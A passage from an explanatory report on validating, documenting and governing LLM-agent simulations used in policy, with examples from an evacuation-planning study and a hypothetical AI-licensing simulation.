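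Analysts should keep a log of each assumption, its effect, its reliability, who made it and who approved it. In the invented race between Alder and Birch, the log would show that the adjudicator's assumed growth rate decides the winner. A named official would then have to approve that assumption before anyone used the result. A separate assurance statement describes the checks and the known limitations. It should also list any checks that analysts ran out of time to do.

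The 2025 edition adds guidance on black-box models, whose workings people can't easily see or understand, and it usually counts AI among them. These models require the same risk assessment as others, although the Government Analysis Function acknowledges that transparency and finding suitable experts will be difficult. A department remains accountable for analysis it buys from a company or university, which would include a simulation.

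The UK's energy department trains reviewers with a model that contains deliberate errors. An accreditation unit could do the same with the licensing simulation, for example by making the simulated regulator approve every tenth application without reading it. If reviewers miss the planted error, their approval of the unaltered simulation is weak evidence that it is sound.

### What a simulation report has to contain

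Reviewers can check only what the modellers have recorded. Agent-based modellers have a standard format for these records, ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), first published in 2006. It covers the model's purpose, its agents and variables, the order of events, the ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, the input data and the rules of behaviour. The format is meant to let a stranger rebuild the model from the description.

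ODD has no place for prompts or for how a program interprets a language model's replies. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) therefore adds five blocks, which describe the agents' memory and reasoning, their identities, the exact models and settings, the validation, and each type of request to a language model. For each type of request, the description includes the full prompt, how the program extracts an action from the reply, and what the program does if it can't.

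Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main request. A reader trying to rebuild one would have had to guess an average of about 25 choices. Almost none of the papers reported how often the program failed to interpret a reply. One person did all the scoring, on a scale from 0 to 2. Papers with policy claims scored 0.72 for describing their requests, compared with 1.00 for papers with claims about mechanisms. The difference may arise because policy simulations tend to be more complex, and the researchers didn't test whether it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, documentation is worse in the papers for which V&V 40 would require the most.

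A missed detail can change a result substantially. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in which agents converge on a shared label. The original instructions ask the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice, and 7 of 20 runs with them settled on the label M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 did, and they agreed in about 5 rounds instead of 16. Six other changes, such as listing past moves in a different order, made no detectable difference.

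The rebuilt version used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original models, so the result may not apply to the original experiment. The original paper included the crucial instruction, but it was easy to overlook. Downes and colleagues argue that a standard place for such details would help, but they haven't yet tested whether their format helps people rebuild simulations more accurately.

Reports should also account for failed runs. Suppose researchers start 100 runs of the licensing simulation and 20 crash. Laboratories evade the licence in 24 of the 80 completed runs, or 30%. The true rate could be anywhere from 24%, if they would have evaded it in none of the crashed runs, to 44%, if they would have evaded it in all of them. The higher figure is plausible if, for example, runs crash when laboratories write very long appeals to the regulator. A reader who sees only the 80 completed runs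 can't know about this uncertainty.

Software can keep many of these records automatically. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that saves each run's settings, random seeds, events and actions, and links them to the hypothesis the run was meant to test. A reviewer can then trace a claim back to the runs behind it. Abandoned hypotheses are also harder to hide if researchers use the program from the start.

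Here is how a vague report on the licensing simulation might differ from a useful one. The entry on untested choices could come from Ye and colleagues' audit card.

| Entry | Vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | "We used Claude" | The exact version and settings for each role, with dates of access |
| Prompts | "Agents had company personas" | The full text, with an example that includes the history of a race |
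| Failed replies | "We extracted the actions" | The code, the number of retries, the fallback action and the failure rate |
| Runs | "We averaged 80 runs" | 100 runs started and 20 crashed, with the reason for each crash |
| Untested choices | "The result is robust" | We tested two models and two persona formats, but only one adjudicator |
| Funding | "Supported by industry" | Who paid, who gave free access to models, and who could request changes before publication |

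### How an emergency team came to trust a simulation

Good documentation doesn't guarantee that officials will use a simulation. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe how one team came to use one. The researchers spent 16 months working with the team, five members of a university's emergency preparedness and communications staff. The team had never routinely used simulations and hadn't promised to act on the results.

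In the first of five versions, 100 agents received a lockdown announcement and discussed it online. The staff cared about misinformation but didn't trust the simulation because they couldn't compare it with real conversations, many of which happen in private channels. Everyone agreed to switch to simulating the university's graduation ceremony, an annual event they could watch.

The second version had 500 agents evacuating a simplified stadium. Staff immediately noticed that it left out wheelchair users, bottlenecks and the volunteers who direct the crowd. Li and colleagues found such omissions useful, because staff often didn't think to mention an important detail until they saw a simulation without it. The third version added these features and had 3,000 agents. Staff trusted it enough to use recordings of it to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony.

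The researchers then attended the ceremony and found that more than half the people there were students' families and friends. The worst congestion occurred near the family seating, where students went to find their relatives. The staff had already begun training people with the simulation, which included only students and volunteers.

The fourth version added families and had about 13,000 agents. Three staff members judged that it matched their experience of an ordinary ceremony, and one pointed out that it reproduced the usual 20 minutes it takes to leave. This gave them enough confidence to try emergencies in the fifth version. In a simulated storm, opening an extra exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible. It also adopted two other proposals, new guidance for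 volunteers and different procedures for different types of emergency.

The staff came to trust the simulation because they could compare it with something familiar, correct it and use it for decisions within their own authority. None of this shows that it correctly predicts how people would behave in an emergency. The researchers added families after watching the ceremony, so the simulation matched that ceremony partly because they had adjusted it to fit. A better test would be to predict congestion at the next ceremony. Even a perfect prediction would only describe people leaving calmly, who may behave differently during a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say they didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

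They think this approach suits problems with a recurring situation to observe, choices that officials control and practical outcomes. Laboratories' response to a new licensing law doesn't meet the first condition. A regulator's workload might meet it once the law has been in force for a year. Applications would arrive regularly, and the regulator could compare simulated waiting times with real ones before changing its staffing.

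### Government use and conditions for it

There is little evidence that governments use LLM-agent simulations. Li and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, policymakers hadn't yet integrated such simulations into their work. Their own case involved a university and didn't concern AI policy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, say that policymakers have adopted them, but their example of a benefit for emergency planning comes from the same university study. They expect adoption in government to be slow. Neither paper documents a government using an LLM-agent simulation to choose an AI policy, though one could have done so privately.

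Luo and colleagues propose three conditions for using these simulations in policy. The first is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The historical data used to check such a simulation may reflect discrimination. For example, if a welfare office has wrongly rejected many disabled applicants, a simulation that matches its records may make those rejections look normal. The researchers want modellers to compare results with the experiences people report and say which groups the simulation can't represent.

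The second condition is that the people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help validate it, and be able to challenge the interpretation of its results before that interpretation informs a recommendation. The third is accountability. The official record should show who made each important choice, the party that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the decision should have a formal way to contest it.

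Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. This rule protects people whom officials have often ignored, but it would work badly for AI laboratories, because a powerful company has an interest in saying that a licence would force it to move abroad. The company's account is useful evidence to check, but it shouldn't automatically take precedence over the simulation.

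The researchers also warn that a simulation can help people cause harm. A model of crowds at a large event can improve an evacuation plan or show an attacker where to do the most damage. Similarly, a list of loopholes found by the licensing simulation would help laboratories exploit them as well as help drafters close them, so the ministry might delay publishing the list until it has amended the bill.

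*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that people may use unvalidated simulations in high-stakes settings. It calls on the research field to adopt shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation methods. With a shared benchmark, an accreditation unit could compare several simulations on the same cases instead of relying on cases each team chose for itself.

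Publishing the data for an AI policy benchmark would create a problem, because there are few past cases and future language models may train on the published answers. The benchmark would therefore need a steady supply of new cases or a set of cases that is kept private.

### When a laboratory's model plays that laboratory

If a designer has Claude play Anthropic and a GPT model play OpenAI, perhaps because each company's executives are likely to consult their own model, then each company will have trained the agent that represents it in a study of how to regulate that company. This could bias the results even if the company didn't intend it to. The model might have learned a favorable view of the company from its public statements, or might behave cautiously because the company trained it to be a safe assistant.

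Designers can test for this by swapping the models. Suppose two simulated laboratories, Alder and Birch, each run on their own language model, and the table shows how often each laboratory evades the licence.

| | Playing Alder | Playing Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's model | 20% | 40% |
| Birch's model | 45% | 25% |

On average, the models evade the licence in 22.5% of runs when they play their own developer and 42.5% when they play its rival. Both averages include each model and each laboratory once, so the 20-point gap can't come only from one model being more cautious or one laboratory having more reason to evade. If designers had only had each model play its own developer, they would have seen the two lowest figures and might have concluded that the licence worked well.

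The test can't show which figures are right. Each model might be biased in favour of its developer, biased against the rival, or more accurate about how its developer actually behaves. Replacing the companies' names with invented ones would show whether the names affect the results, although a model might still recognise a company from its description. The best evidence would be each laboratory's record under earlier rules. Without that evidence, the report should give the results for every pairing and treat the choice of model as a source of uncertainty.

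Using only a third company's model doesn't remove the problem, because that company may also gain or lose from the law. The same may be true of the developer of an openly available model, but reviewers can at least rerun the simulation without any company's help.

Financial interests create a similar conflict. The Pentagon's auditors found that contractors had a financial incentive to please the sponsors of wargames. Downes and colleagues, for instance, work for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to language models. Readers should know this, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. In a study of licensing, a laboratory that provides money, staff or free access to its model shouldn't choose the validation tests or decide whether the results are published. The laboratory may still be the only source of some facts, such as how long it takes to prepare a training run. The modellers can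 use those facts if they record their source and test how much the conclusion changes when the figures change.
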